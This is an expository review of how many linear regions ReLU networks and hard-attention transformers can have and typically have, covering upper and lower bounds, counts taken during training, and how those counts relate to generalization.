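With several heads, two inputs are in the same joint cell if every head picks the same key for both. Overlaying the heads' diagrams gives the joint cells. In the polytope picture from the last section, each head's polytope is the convex hull of its keys after they are mapped back into the d-dimensional stream. Overlaying the diagrams corresponds to adding the polytopes, as in the three-neuron example, an operation called a Minkowski sum. Each corner of the sum corresponds to one joint cell. Since each corner is a sum of corners, one from each head's polytope, there are at most Nᴴ joint cells.

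In low dimensions the heads can't reach that number. The scores have no bias term, so doubling x doubles every score and doesn't change which key scores highest. Every cell is therefore a cone with its tip at the origin. In the plane, the cones of one head are sectors between at most N rays. Three heads with eight keys each have at most 24 rays in total, so they form at most 24 joint cells, compared with 8³ = 512. In general, the number of cones equals the number of pieces they cut on a sphere around the origin, which has d − 1 dimensions. Su and Liu prove that when H is at least d, the number of joint cells grows no faster than (HN)^(d − 1).

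They present this as a geometric reason for using several heads. A standard transformer splits its d dimensions among the heads, so the number of weights in an attention layer doesn't depend on the number of heads. With d = 512 and N = 512, one head can have up to 512 cells, and eight heads can have up to 512⁸, or about 5 × 10²¹. Eight heads can therefore combine values in many more ways than one, but the calculation doesn't show that trained models use those combinations, or that this is why multi-head models perform better.

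### Several layers

On each joint cell, attention adds a constant to x, so the vector that reaches the MLP block is an affine function of x. As in a deep ReLU network, the MLP's m neurons can therefore split the cell into at most R(m, d) pieces. In Su and Liu's example, two routing cells in the plane and two neurons give 2 × 4 = 8 pieces. When H is below d, a whole layer has at most Nᴴ × R(m, d) regions. As before, the counts multiply from layer to layer, which gives

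(Nᴴ × R(m, d))ᴸ

regions after L layers. The proof also assumes that no layer flattens an entire region onto a boundary of the next one, for instance onto a set where two keys tie and hard attention has no winner.

If we hold everything except N constant, this bound grows like N^(HL). When H is at least d, it grows like N^((d − 1)L). Both cases fit in one expression, N^(min(H, d − 1) × L). Su and Liu then construct weights that reach this number:

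1. Each head h reads two coordinates of the stream, x_h and x_d, where x_d stays close to ½. Its keys are (p, −p²/2) for N evenly spaced values of p between 0 and 1. The score x_h·p − x_d·p²/2 is largest for the p nearest to x_h/x_d, so the head sorts this ratio into N equal intervals.
2. Inside each interval lies a narrow window. The value attached to the winning key slides that window so that it centers on ½.
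3. The MLP block stretches the window by a factor of 8N, until it fills the range from 0 to 1 again.
4. The next layer repeats the process on the stretched output.

Each layer maps N^min(H, d − 1) separate boxes onto the same domain, much as the folding construction of Montúfar and colleagues does with ReLU neurons. Su and Liu check that all the resulting boxes have different affine functions. Only d − 1 coordinates are available for sorting because one coordinate, x_d, must act as the missing bias term.

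### The numbers for a model the size of GPT-2

GPT-2 small reads up to 1,024 tokens and has 768 dimensions and 12 layers, with 12 heads per layer. The exponent is 12 × 12 = 144, so a hard-attention ReLU transformer of this size, without normalization, can have at least 1024¹⁴⁴, or about 3 × 10⁴³³, regions.

The upper bound is much larger, because the expression in N leaves out the factor for the MLP blocks. Each block contributes a factor of 4 × 10⁷⁴⁸, the number of regions from the last section, and the full bound is about 10⁹⁴¹⁷. Attention contributes a factor of only 10⁴³³. A single MLP block, with every other part of the model switched off, has more regions than the 12-layer construction guarantees. Su and Liu's bounds match only in how they grow with N when everything else is held constant. At GPT-2's dimensions, attention's factor in the upper bound would equal the combined factor from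 the MLP blocks only for a text of about 10⁶² tokens.

The construction also has the same weakness as Telgarsky's sawtooth. Each layer multiplies its slope by 8N, so the slope is about 10⁴⁷ after 12 layers. Each box is then about 10⁻⁴⁷ wide in the coordinates the heads sort. Neighboring 64-bit floating-point numbers near ½ are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so 64-bit arithmetic could not represent inputs in most of the boxes.

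The first version of Su and Liu's paper put the exponent at d × L. For the same dimensions, that gives 1024⁹²¹⁶, or about 10²⁷⁷⁴³, which is far above the current upper bound. Su and Liu give no reason for the revision, but much of the gap comes from applying the old formula to a model with 12 heads, when it covered only models with at least d. A standard transformer gives each head d/H dimensions, so d heads would have one dimension each, and in one dimension only the largest or smallest key can ever score highest. For 12 heads, the first version's general theorem also gives an exponent of 144 on N.

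The correction changes the exponent from d to d − 1 for models with many heads, probably because the queries have no bias term. With a bias, each of d heads could sort its own coordinate into N intervals without using another coordinate as a constant, and the exponent d would be possible. The construction in the current version's proof explicitly uses no such affine step. The first version was also inconsistent about the exponent, since its theorem about one layer gave d/2, rounded down, and its theorem about depth used d.

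### Transformers that imitate maxout networks

Su and Liu vary one token's vector and keep the context constant, whereas *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (Gu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) lets all the tokens vary. It starts from maxout networks, which generalize ReLU networks by letting each neuron output the largest of several affine functions.

An attention head can directly compute the maximum of a list of numbers if it uses them as both scores and values. Hard attention returns the maximum, and softmax returns a close approximation if the model multiplies the scores by a large constant λ. For the numbers 1 and 2, softmax gives 1.73 with λ = 1 and 1.99995 with λ = 10.

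The harder part is that an MLP block applies the same weights at every position, but a maxout layer needs different weights for each input. Gu and colleagues add a different offset to each token's vector to move the tokens into separate parts of the space, so that a single piecewise linear MLP can apply a different affine map to each token. One attention layer then adds up the results across tokens, and another takes the maxima. In total, three transformer layers imitate one maxout layer. The imitation is exact on any bounded set of inputs with hard attention, and within any chosen error ε with softmax if λ is of order 1/ε.

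This lets them use Montúfar and colleagues' lower bound for maxout networks, which grows exponentially with depth. For example, a 12-layer transformer with a 31-dimensional stream, 20 heads and 140 neurons in each MLP block can have at least 7⁶ × 67, or about 7.9 million, regions when its input is four tokens that each carry one number. Every three additional layers multiply this bound by 49.

Since a softmax transformer has no linear regions, Gu and colleagues say that an architecture can realize n regions if, with suitable weights, it can approximate some function with n linear regions as closely as desired on every bounded set. The result therefore describes which functions an architecture can approximate, and it gives no way to compute a count for a model with fixed weights.

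The construction is also too large for real models. For 1,024 tokens, it needs a residual stream with more than a million dimensions and more than a million heads. Gu and colleagues' theorem on the converse problem, representing any given piecewise linear function, is similarly inefficient. It uses 93 layers for a function of two numbers with two regions, although one ReLU neuron can compute max(0, x), which also has two regions. They prove no upper bound on the number of regions.

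### A transformer that reads one token

When the text has only one token, softmax always gives it a weight of 1. The head then multiplies x by its value and output matrices and adds the result to the stream, which is a linear operation at any temperature. In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) conclude that a transformer reading a single token is piecewise affine if its MLP blocks are. Their proof doesn't require hard attention or fixed keys, but their formulas leave out normalization.

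Ma and Wolfinger do not give a count of regions. The single-token model is a ReLU network with skip connections, so the layer-by-layer bound applies, and for GPT-2 small's dimensions it is about 10⁸⁹⁸⁴. One-token texts can reach at most 50,257 regions, because GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each token gives the network one input vector.

For longer texts, Ma and Wolfinger split each attention layer's output into what a token would get from attending only to itself and a remainder, Δ. The token's vector passes through the single-token network, and adding Δ at each layer moves it to another point, which may be in a different region. The split is exact, but the full model still isn't piecewise affine, because Δ depends on the text through softmax. A later section covers how they use these regions to interpret the vectors.

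They handle smooth activations such as GELU by replacing each one with a ReLU network that stays within an error ε of it on a chosen dataset. The replacement has linear regions, but their number depends on ε, because a closer approximation to a curve needs more straight pieces. This method therefore gives no definite region count for a GELU model.

### How much the assumptions matter

| | Su and Liu | Gu and colleagues | Ma and Wolfinger |
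|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | One token's vector | All tokens | The only token |
| Keys | Fixed | Vary with the input | No effect |
| Attention | Hard | Hard, or softmax as an approximation | Softmax or hard |
| MLP activation | ReLU | ReLU | Any piecewise linear function |
| Normalization | None | None | None |
| Result | Matching upper and lower bounds in the power of N | Lower bound, exponential in depth | Piecewise affine, no count |

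Fixing the keys is a fairly mild restriction for a language model when only the last token's vector changes. In models like GPT-2, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the keys at all earlier positions stay constant in every layer, and only the last token's own key changes. The assumption fails when earlier tokens change too, because the keys at all later positions can then change with them.

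Normalization matters more because it changes the MLP's boundaries. With RMSNorm, a neuron with a nonzero bias switches where w·x equals a constant times the length of x, which is a curved surface, and the function on either side is no longer affine. RMSNorm would not change the cells of a single head, since dividing a query by its length doesn't affect which key scores highest.

Su and Liu's results on softmax recover part of the picture. Let τ be the temperature, the number by which attention divides the scores before softmax. At any temperature, the key with the largest weight is the one that hard attention would pick, and the places where two keys tie are the same. If the winner's score leads every other score by at least δ, the other keys together get at most

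(N − 1) × e^(−δ/τ)

of the weight. The head's output is then close to the winner's value, and its slope is also small, within similar bounds. Away from the boundaries, softmax attention therefore behaves almost like hard attention, with narrow transition bands in between when τ is small.

How much of the space is far enough from a boundary depends on τ. Su and Liu's example has 512 tokens, 64-dimensional queries and keys, and a lead of 2 for the top-scoring key. They set τ to 1/√64 = 0.125, which gives that key more than 99.99% of the weight. But standard attention divides the scores by √64, so τ should be 8. The top key then gets about 0.25% if the other 511 all trail by 2, barely more than the 0.20% it would get from an even split. To guarantee the top key 99% of the weight among 1,024 keys, its lead would have to be about 11.5 after scaling.

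In the model without normalization, every cell contains queries with such a lead, because lengthening a query multiplies all the score differences. Normalization fixes the length of the vectors, so the approximation may not hold anywhere inside a narrow cell. A head that spreads its weight over many tokens is also far from the hard limit at that input, so the bounds give no useful guarantee.

### Applying the bounds to a trained model

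As with feedforward networks, the maximum is the same for a trained model and a randomly initialized one, and it isn't a typical value. Su and Liu counted regions in randomly weighted hard-attention transformers with a two-dimensional input and two to five tokens (N). They sampled two million points and recorded which keys had the highest scores and which neurons were on. With one layer, the count grew roughly as N to the power 0.13, while the attention factor in the maximum is proportional to N. The samples give only a lower estimate and the range of N is tiny, but there is also reason to expect slow growth, because a random key inside the convex hull of the others never has the highest score, so adding it creates no new cell.

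A trained transformer also doesn't have a single region count. Its keys come from the text, so each prompt produces a different power diagram, and N is the length of the prompt. We could still compute the diagram for a particular model, head and prompt. Testing whether a key is a corner of the convex hull is a small optimization problem, and the number of corners depends on the learned weights, while N does not. Ma and Wolfinger say that counting regions does not by itself make a model interpretable, and instead look at which region a vector occupies.

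The theorem describes a real constraint on the architecture. In the hard limit, one head can add at most N different vectors to the stream at a given position, and 12 heads together can add at most N¹² combinations. With 1,024 tokens, that is about 10³⁶ joint cells per layer. A single prompt can occupy at most 1,024 of them.

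## How many regions random and trained networks have

In 2019, Hanin and Rolnick published two papers on how many regions networks actually have, rather than the maximum they could have. They proved that networks with random weights have far fewer regions on average than this maximum, and their experiments suggested that training changes the number only modestly. Most later counts extend these results or test where they hold.

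### Regions along a line

Suppose a straight line runs through input space, and let s be one neuron's weighted sum of inputs, without the bias. The neuron switches on or off wherever s equals minus the bias. Over a short step of length dt, s changes by its slope times dt. If the bias is random, the chance of a switch during that step is therefore at most C × |slope| × dt, where C is the highest value of the bias's probability density. Adding up the steps over a stretch of length ℓ gives an average of at most C × G × ℓ switches, where G is an upper limit on the average size of the slope. Each switch adds at most one region, so N neurons produce on average at most

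1 + C × G × ℓ × N

regions.

The number of layers does not appear in this formula. If the biases come from a standard normal distribution, C is about 0.4, so with G = 1, 100 neurons give an average of at most 41 regions on a stretch of length 1. The maximum for ten layers of ten neurons is 11¹⁰ regions, or about 26 billion.

Hanin and Rolnick prove this for any network with randomly distributed weights and biases. For standard initial weights, they also prove a lower bound proportional to N. They explain that a typical neuron switches only a few times along a line. To switch many times, its weighted sum would have to cross the same level repeatedly, which requires either steep slopes or weights that fit together precisely. Standard initial weights provide neither if the network is much wider than it is deep. In narrow, deep networks, the upper bound on the slope can grow exponentially with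 the ratio of depth to width.

Telgarsky's sawtooth has slopes of 2ᵏ, steep enough for the formula to allow about 2ᵏ regions, but its weights must be precise so that each layer folds its input in exactly the right place. Each later layer doubles any error, so a shift of 0.01 grows to 0.64 after six layers. This is why Hanin and Rolnick removed most of the teeth by adding slight noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

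### Regions in a space of many dimensions

In their other 2019 paper, Hanin and Rolnick bound the average number of activation regions inside a cube in a d-dimensional input space. If the network has at least as many neurons as inputs and the cube is not too small, the average number per unit of volume is at most

(T × N)ᵈ / d!

where T is a constant that depends on the slopes and the bias density, much like C × G above. The theorem assumes that weights and biases have probability densities, that no two connections share a weight, and that the slopes and the bias density stay below fixed limits. A network with fewer neurons than inputs has at most 2ᴺ regions, as before.

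The factorial comes from counting the corners of the regions. In d dimensions, d boundaries typically meet at a point, and the number of such points largely determines the number of regions. There are C(N, d) ways to choose d of the N neurons, which is close to Nᵈ/d! when N is much larger than d. For 96 neurons and two inputs, the approximation gives 96²/2 = 4,608.

The theorem limits the density of regions, not their total number. Multiplying every bias by 10 moves every boundary ten times farther from the origin, which lowers the density near the origin but leaves the total unchanged. Hanin and Rolnick argue, without a full proof, that the average total should be about Nᵈ/d!, with no constant T. This is also the leading term of Zaslavsky's formula for a single layer of N neurons. Under standard initial weights, neurons in early and late layers have slopes of about the same size, so each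 neuron should cut about the same number of regions whatever its layer.

If they are right, depth has little effect on the average number of regions. They suspect that depth instead affects the spread, which is zero for a single layer in general position.

### How to count regions exactly

Counting the regions along a line is simple. A program starts with one interval and goes through the network layer by layer. Within each interval, every neuron's pre-activation is an affine function of position, so it crosses zero at most once, and the program splits the interval at any crossing.

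Hanin and Rolnick extend the method to planes. Their program keeps a list of polygons, each with the affine function that the network computes on it, and adds one neuron at a time. If a neuron's pre-activation is positive at some corners of a polygon and negative at others, the neuron's boundary cuts the polygon in two. The method also works in higher dimensions, but the list grows roughly like Nᵈ/d!.

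Other programs start in one region, cross each of its borders into the neighboring regions, and continue until they find no new ones. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that the regions of a network with d inputs have at most 2d neighbors on average, whatever the network's width and depth, and that the average approaches 2d as networks grow. With 768 inputs, the average is at most 1,536 neighbors. Gaines and Bi consider calculating all the regions intractable for most networks.

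The largest complete enumerations cover networks that are small by current standards. *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024) lists more than a hundred million regions in networks trained on part of EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. A single layer of 27 neurons with at least 27 inputs has 2²⁷, or about 134 million, regions. The implementation requires the first layer to be no wider than the input.

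For larger networks, researchers usually count regions in a two-dimensional slice. Humayun, Balestriero and Balakrishnan (2023), in *SplineCam*, compute every region that crosses a chosen part of input space, without sampling. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) says the method can handle industrial-scale networks on GPUs, but that the chosen part is typically a bounded piece of a plane. Extending the method efficiently to more dimensions is still future work. Slices can miss a lot because a plane in a 784-dimensional space shows how the network behaves on mixtures of three images, and most of those mixtures don't look like real images.

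### Counts during training

The average-case theorems assume limits on the slopes and the bias density, and Hanin and Rolnick say these limits may not hold during training. They therefore trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, and counted regions as the networks trained. The networks reached 95–98% accuracy on test images.

Hanin and Rolnick counted regions along lines through the origin and a randomly chosen training image, averaging over six runs with 100 lines each. The count started very close to the number of neurons, fell slightly early in training, then rose, and stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). For three layers of 64 neurons, the starting value would be about 192, while the maximum on a line is 65³ = 274,625. *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input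 Distributions and Linear Regions* (2023) reports similar results over 100 epochs for three layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons.

On planes through the origin and two training images, the count started at about N²/2 for a network of N neurons and again changed little over 20 epochs. A network with three layers of 20 neurons, for example, should start with about 1,800 regions in such a plane. Hanin and Rolnick averaged the measured counts over ten runs with five planes each.

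These lines and planes extend to infinity, so the counts don't show where the regions are. The initial biases had a standard deviation of only 0.001, which puts most boundaries very close to the origin. On a line through the origin, about 99% of the first layer's boundaries initially cross within a distance of 1 from the origin, while a digit image is about 9 away if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The origin is a blank image, so at the start of training the count mostly describes how the network behaves near a blank image.

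Counts in bounded areas change more during training. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, and counted every region in the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. In a network with three layers of 64 neurons, the count rose from 4,112 to 7,082 over 100 epochs. On a five-class task, it rose from 4,113 to 8,579.

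The training objective can matter even more. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, compared networks trained with labels to self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, for example by being trained to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. They used the same main network for every method and applied SplineCam to a slice through three images from different classes. The table gives some of their results for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

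| Training method | MNIST regions | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, with labels | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| Triplet loss, with labels | 7,365 | 85.3% | 41,413 | 82.0% |
| SimCLR, self-supervised | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| MoCo, self-supervised | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimSiam, self-supervised | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |

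On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier has almost ten times as many regions as SimCLR. Muthivhi and van Zyl suggest that training a network to give two copies of an image similar outputs also gives the copies similar activation patterns, which merges regions. They describe the accuracies as comparable, but SimCLR's is more than four points lower than the classifier's on both datasets.

Networks of the same size can differ tenfold in the number of linear regions in a slice, so training can affect this count far more than the 2019 MNIST experiments suggested. These differences are still small compared with the gap between typical counts and the maximum.

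### Memorizing random labels

Training on easy tasks might leave the count low because those tasks don't require more regions. Random labels are a harder test, since the network can fit them only by memorizing each example. Neighboring points can then have opposite labels, so extra regions should help.

Hanin and Rolnick trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons, 96 in total, on MNIST with a varying fraction of the labels randomized. They counted regions along 100 lines and averaged over 40 runs. The number of regions stayed near the predicted 96 and rose only slightly as the network memorized more labels. They then trained the same architecture for 2,000 epochs on random points in the plane with random binary labels. The count increased slightly with the number of points, until the task became too hard and training failed.

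Qi and colleagues used the same layer sizes and also assigned random labels to random points in the plane, but they trained for up to 50,000 epochs. These are their average counts in the bounded square over five runs:

| Points to memorize | At the start | 100 epochs | 10,000 epochs | 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,219 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 1,511 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
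| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,288 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,457 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 289 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 | 68 | 41 |

The network gained regions when trained on up to 2,000 points, but lost most of its initial regions when trained on 5,000 or 10,000. The 41 regions it had left are very few for 96 neurons, since nine straight lines can divide the plane into 46. At 10,000 points the network also failed to form a useful decision boundary, the line between inputs that it assigns to different classes. Qi and colleagues call this loss of regions expressivity saturation.

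The two studies agree more than they seem to, since in both the network gained regions when trained on the easier tasks and failed to learn the hardest ones. A network of this size has roughly 2,300 weights and biases, and its region count starts to collapse between 2,000 and 5,000 points, about where we would expect it to become unable to memorize them all. A network that can't memorize random labels does best by predicting the same probabilities everywhere, and a constant function has only one region. Losing regions is then a symptom of failing to fit the data, which we could also see from the training accuracy.

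This does not explain why Qi and colleagues' final count peaked at 500 points and had fallen by more than half at 2,000, before the network should have run out of capacity. Hanin and Rolnick also trained on 5,000 points, and their count did not collapse at their usual learning rate of 0.001, although training failed at 0.01. Batch size may matter, because Qi and colleagues used batches of 32 examples and Hanin and Rolnick used 128, and smaller batches make each training step noisier. The area counted may matter too, because Qi and colleagues' count misses boundaries that move out of the square but remain elsewhere in the plane.

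The choice of optimizer also had a large effect. With 5,000 points, the network had 452 regions after 10,000 epochs with the Adam optimizer and 962 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The second count is only 16% below the starting count, though Qi and colleagues describe both as collapsed. Their starting counts have a standard deviation of at most 3 across the five runs. Counts from independent random weights should vary much more in a fixed square, so the runs may have shared their initial weights. If so, the results depend heavily on one starting point.

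Qi and colleagues tried two variations relevant to larger networks. With three inputs instead of two, the 96-neuron network began with about 12,657 regions. After 100 epochs, it had 12,209 when trained on 10,000 points and 6,163 when trained on 100,000. The second variation added a skip connection from the first hidden layer to the third, similar to but simpler than those in a transformer. The number of regions still collapsed, ending at 115 when the network was trained on 10,000 points in the plane.

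### Networks built to have more regions

The number of linear regions stayed far below the maximum whether networks were trained on easy tasks or random labels. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2025), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, argue that gradient descent has trouble creating regions because it adjusts weights based on the effect of tiny changes. If a neuron's pre-activation never crosses zero on the inputs in question, a tiny change won't make it cross, so the gradient contains no information about the region that a larger change would create.

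Milkert and colleagues solve this by restricting the weights so that a network with d layers always has 2ᵈ regions. Each layer computes a triangle like Telgarsky's tooth, but its peak can be at any point between 0 and 1. Training moves the peaks instead of changing the weights directly, so the number of regions stays the same. Each layer uses four neurons: two for the triangle, one that adds the triangle waves from all layers into the output, and one that supplies the bias. The waves shrink from layer to layer at a rate that makes their sum approach a smooth curve. After this pretraining phase, they remove the restriction and train all weights normally.

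One experiment used networks with five layers, 20 neurons and 32 regions to approximate smooth functions of one variable. For x³ between 0 and 1, the best of 30 runs had a mean squared error of 7.9 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the best network with standard random weights. The gap in average error was much larger, but about half of the standard networks failed completely because their neurons switched off for every input.

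With k straight pieces of equal length, the smallest possible mean squared error for x³ on this interval is about 1/(60k⁴), so four times as many pieces reduce the error by a factor of more than 250. The standard network's error corresponds to about five pieces and the new network's to about 21, which explains the size of the improvement. The extra regions also helped between the training points. After training on only ten points, the new network's best error on unseen points was about 40 times smaller than the standard network's.

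Classification showed no such benefit. Milkert and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, with layers built from their networks and retrained them on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. The new version learned faster at first but reached about the same accuracy as the original. Lifting the restriction partway through training did not seem to matter, unlike in the one-variable tests. They conclude that classification may not need very precise decision boundaries. More regions help when the task is to match a smooth curve to many decimal places, which is quite different from predicting the next token.

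### Counts at the scale of a transformer

Hanin and Rolnick's average is much smaller than the maximum, but it is still very large. For a plain ReLU network with 768 inputs and 36,864 neurons, the sizes of GPT-2 small's residual stream and its 12 MLP blocks, Nᵈ/d! is about 10¹⁶²³. The crude upper bound of 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ is about 10¹¹⁰⁹⁷, and the layer-by-layer bound is about 10⁸⁹⁸⁴.

The average is therefore a tiny fraction of either bound but, as with a single MLP block, still far more regions than any model's inputs could reach. The estimate is also very sensitive to the constant T in the cube theorem, because the theorem raises T to the power d. If T were 2 instead of 1, the bound per unit of volume would be 2⁷⁶⁸ (about 10²³¹) times as large.

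Transformers also differ from the networks in these theorems. Hanin and Rolnick believe that their results extend to networks with residual connections but did not check the details. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) compares 50 randomly initialized networks with skip connections to 50 without, at each of several sizes, and finds that those with skip connections have more regions on average. Some transformers have no biases in their MLP blocks, so every first-layer boundary passes through the origin. The theorem doesn't cover that case, although Hanin and Rolnick show separately that zero biases only reduce the number of activation regions. The theory doesn't cover attention or normalization.

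No one appears to have counted all the regions of a trained transformer. For a single ReLU block in general position, counting is unnecessary because Zaslavsky's formula gives the total. It is more informative to count how many of those regions real inputs reach. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) does this for a small two-layer transformer whose ReLU blocks have no biases, recording which neurons are on in each block for 220,738 samples. The samples produced 67,313 different activation patterns in the first block and 145,834 in the second, with 256 neurons in use.

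These numbers are lower bounds. In the second block, at least 70,930 patterns must have occurred exactly once, so a larger sample would almost certainly find many more. The counts also treat each block separately, so they don't describe how the whole model divides its input space. Without the same count for random weights, we can't tell whether training increased or reduced the number of patterns.

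*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions of the residual stream in which a language model's output hardly changes, and argues that they are much larger than activation regions. Its evidence for their size is indirect, and it leaves open how many there are and how the number changes during training.

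## Region counts and test accuracy across networks

Networks of the same size can differ tenfold in the number of regions near the data, so in principle we could use the region count to predict which of several trained networks will do best on new examples. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers trained between 2018 and 2022, which are small by current standards and contain no attention layers.

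### Boundary crossings and gradient size

In the largest of these studies, *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small color photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The networks had 2 to 65 layers and up to 65,536 neurons per layer, and they varied in activation function, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and initial weights. To separate generalization from the ability to fit the data, they kept only networks that classified every training image correctly, or at least 99.9% of them on CIFAR-100. That left 2,160 for CIFAR-10 and 2,097 for CIFAR-100.

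They computed two quantities for each network. The first is the number of transitions, or times a neuron switches on or off, along a closed path in input space. The path runs through copies of a test image shifted sideways, so it stays close to realistic images. The second is the size of the input-output Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each class probability with respect to each pixel. They measured this size as the square root of the sum of the squared entries, averaged over test images.

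Novak and colleagues then compared the Jacobian and the number of transitions with the generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Networks with a larger Jacobian had a larger gap on all four image datasets. The number of transitions did not generally correlate with the gap. The paper presents these results as scatter plots without correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say how much better the Jacobian predicted the gap.

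Transitions tracked the generalization gap better in comparisons between pairs of networks that differed in only one respect. Networks trained on correct labels had fewer transitions and a smaller gap than the same networks trained on random labels. The same was true of networks trained with data augmentation (extra copies of the images, shifted or flipped) compared with those trained without it, and of networks with ReLU compared with those with a saturating activation function. Transitions did not track the gap in the comparison between training on small batches and training on the full dataset at once.

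Network size probably explains the difference. Among networks of the same size, fewer transitions are associated with better generalization. But larger networks have more neurons that can switch, and in this study they also often generalized better. The best network had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the training images. These two trends work against each other when we compare networks of different sizes.

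However, the Jacobian depends on a network's confidence as well as its steepness. With two classes, the derivative of a class probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the difference between the network's raw scores. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so a confident network can have a small Jacobian even if its raw scores are steep. Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the raw scores, which leaves out confidence, predicted test performance less well. Some of the Jacobian's advantage over region counts may therefore come from confidence.

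### Different regions at the same accuracy

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, examined how much linear regions differ between networks with almost the same accuracy. They trained six networks on MNIST, each with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Two were plain, two used batch normalization (which rescales each neuron's pre-activations using the average and spread over a batch of examples), and two used dropout (which switches off random neurons during training). They trained one network of each kind at a learning rate of 0.001 and the other at 0.0001.

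A region of such a network is the set of inputs that satisfy 4,640 linear inequalities, one for each neuron and two for each pixel. Listing the region's corners would be impractical, but a computer can quickly find the point that maximizes a given score. For each of 1,000 test images, Zhang and Wu searched the image's region for the point that the network rated most likely to be a 0, then a 1, and so on. They counted how many of the ten digits the network assigned somewhere in the region. They also measured the distance from the test image to the farthest of the ten points, as a rough indication of the region's size. Two images can be at most 56 apart.

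| Network | Learning rate | Test accuracy | Digits assigned within one region | Distance to farthest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.001 | 97.8% | 1.12 | 26.4 |
| Batch normalization | 0.001 | 97.9% | 1.08 | 14.9 |
| Dropout | 0.001 | 97.5% | 1.01 | 25.3 |
| Plain | 0.0001 | 98.0% | 8.77 | 23.8 |
| Batch normalization | 0.0001 | 98.3% | 2.62 | 7.6 |
| Dropout | 0.0001 | 98.2% | 1.05 | 25.4 |

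At the lower learning rate, the plain network assigned almost nine different digits within the region containing a typical test image, where it computes a single affine function. The dropout network assigned about one, but the two networks' accuracies differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Hanin and Rolnick conjectured that a network is unlikely to classify two points in the same region differently. Zhang and Wu's results contradict this, although most of the points they found probably don't look like real digits.

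Batch normalization also produced narrower regions and more of them around each test image. Its effect on the number of classes per region did not carry over to the convolutional networks that Zhang and Wu trained on CIFAR-10. These results show that very different regions can give about the same test accuracy, but we can't determine which kind is best from six networks with nearly equal accuracy.

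### Counting bends and measuring them

In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) studied two standard types of image classifier, an eight-layer VGG network and an 18-layer ResNet. Novak and colleagues had counted regions by checking evenly spaced points along each path, which can miss narrow regions. Gamba and colleagues instead calculated where the path next crosses a region boundary, stepped just past it and repeated. They did this along 1,024 closed paths, each through eight shifted copies of a training image.

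They compared the number of regions on a path with a measure they call absolute deviation. For each straight segment of the path, this is the area between the network's output and the line joining its outputs at the two ends. For example, as t goes from 0 to 1, the function max(0, 2t − 1) has two regions and a deviation of 0.25. A function with 100 linear pieces that stays within 0.001 of the straight line has 50 times as many regions, but its deviation is at most 0.001.

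The table gives the share of paths on which each measure was higher after a change to the CIFAR-10 training.

| Change | VGG, regions | VGG, deviation | ResNet, regions | ResNet, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing data augmentation | 66% | 98% | 3% | 100% |
| Making 20% of labels noisy | 0% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Making all labels noisy | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Training the network at all | 100% | 100% | 79% | 100% |

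All of these changes should make the function less smooth, and the deviation rose on nearly every path. The region count was inconsistent, rising with noisy labels on most paths in the ResNet but on almost none in the VGG network. This limits the generality of Novak and colleagues' findings that random labels add transitions and data augmentation removes them. In Gamba and colleagues' ResNet, data augmentation added regions on 97% of paths.

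Within a single network, the number of regions on a path was also only weakly related to the deviation on that path. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values and runs from −1 to 1, was between −0.15 and 0.27. Across all the networks, deviation predicted test error better than the region count did, and networks with the same count could have very different test errors. This agrees with Novak and colleagues' finding that a measure of how much the output varies works better than a count of boundaries.

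Gamba and colleagues' clearest result comes from widening the ResNet step by step, with 20% of the training labels noisy. The test error first fell, then rose to a peak at the width where the network could just fit all the labels. Beyond that width it fell again, a pattern called double descent. The deviation was low in the narrowest networks, peaked at the same width as the test error and then fell with it. The number of regions kept rising with width, but in the widest networks neighboring regions had more similar affine maps.

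Gamba and colleagues measured deviation along one-dimensional paths around training images and did not propose it as a new predictor of generalization. They used the linear regions to calculate the deviation exactly, but it depends only on the network's outputs, so we could estimate it even for a transformer with smooth activations.

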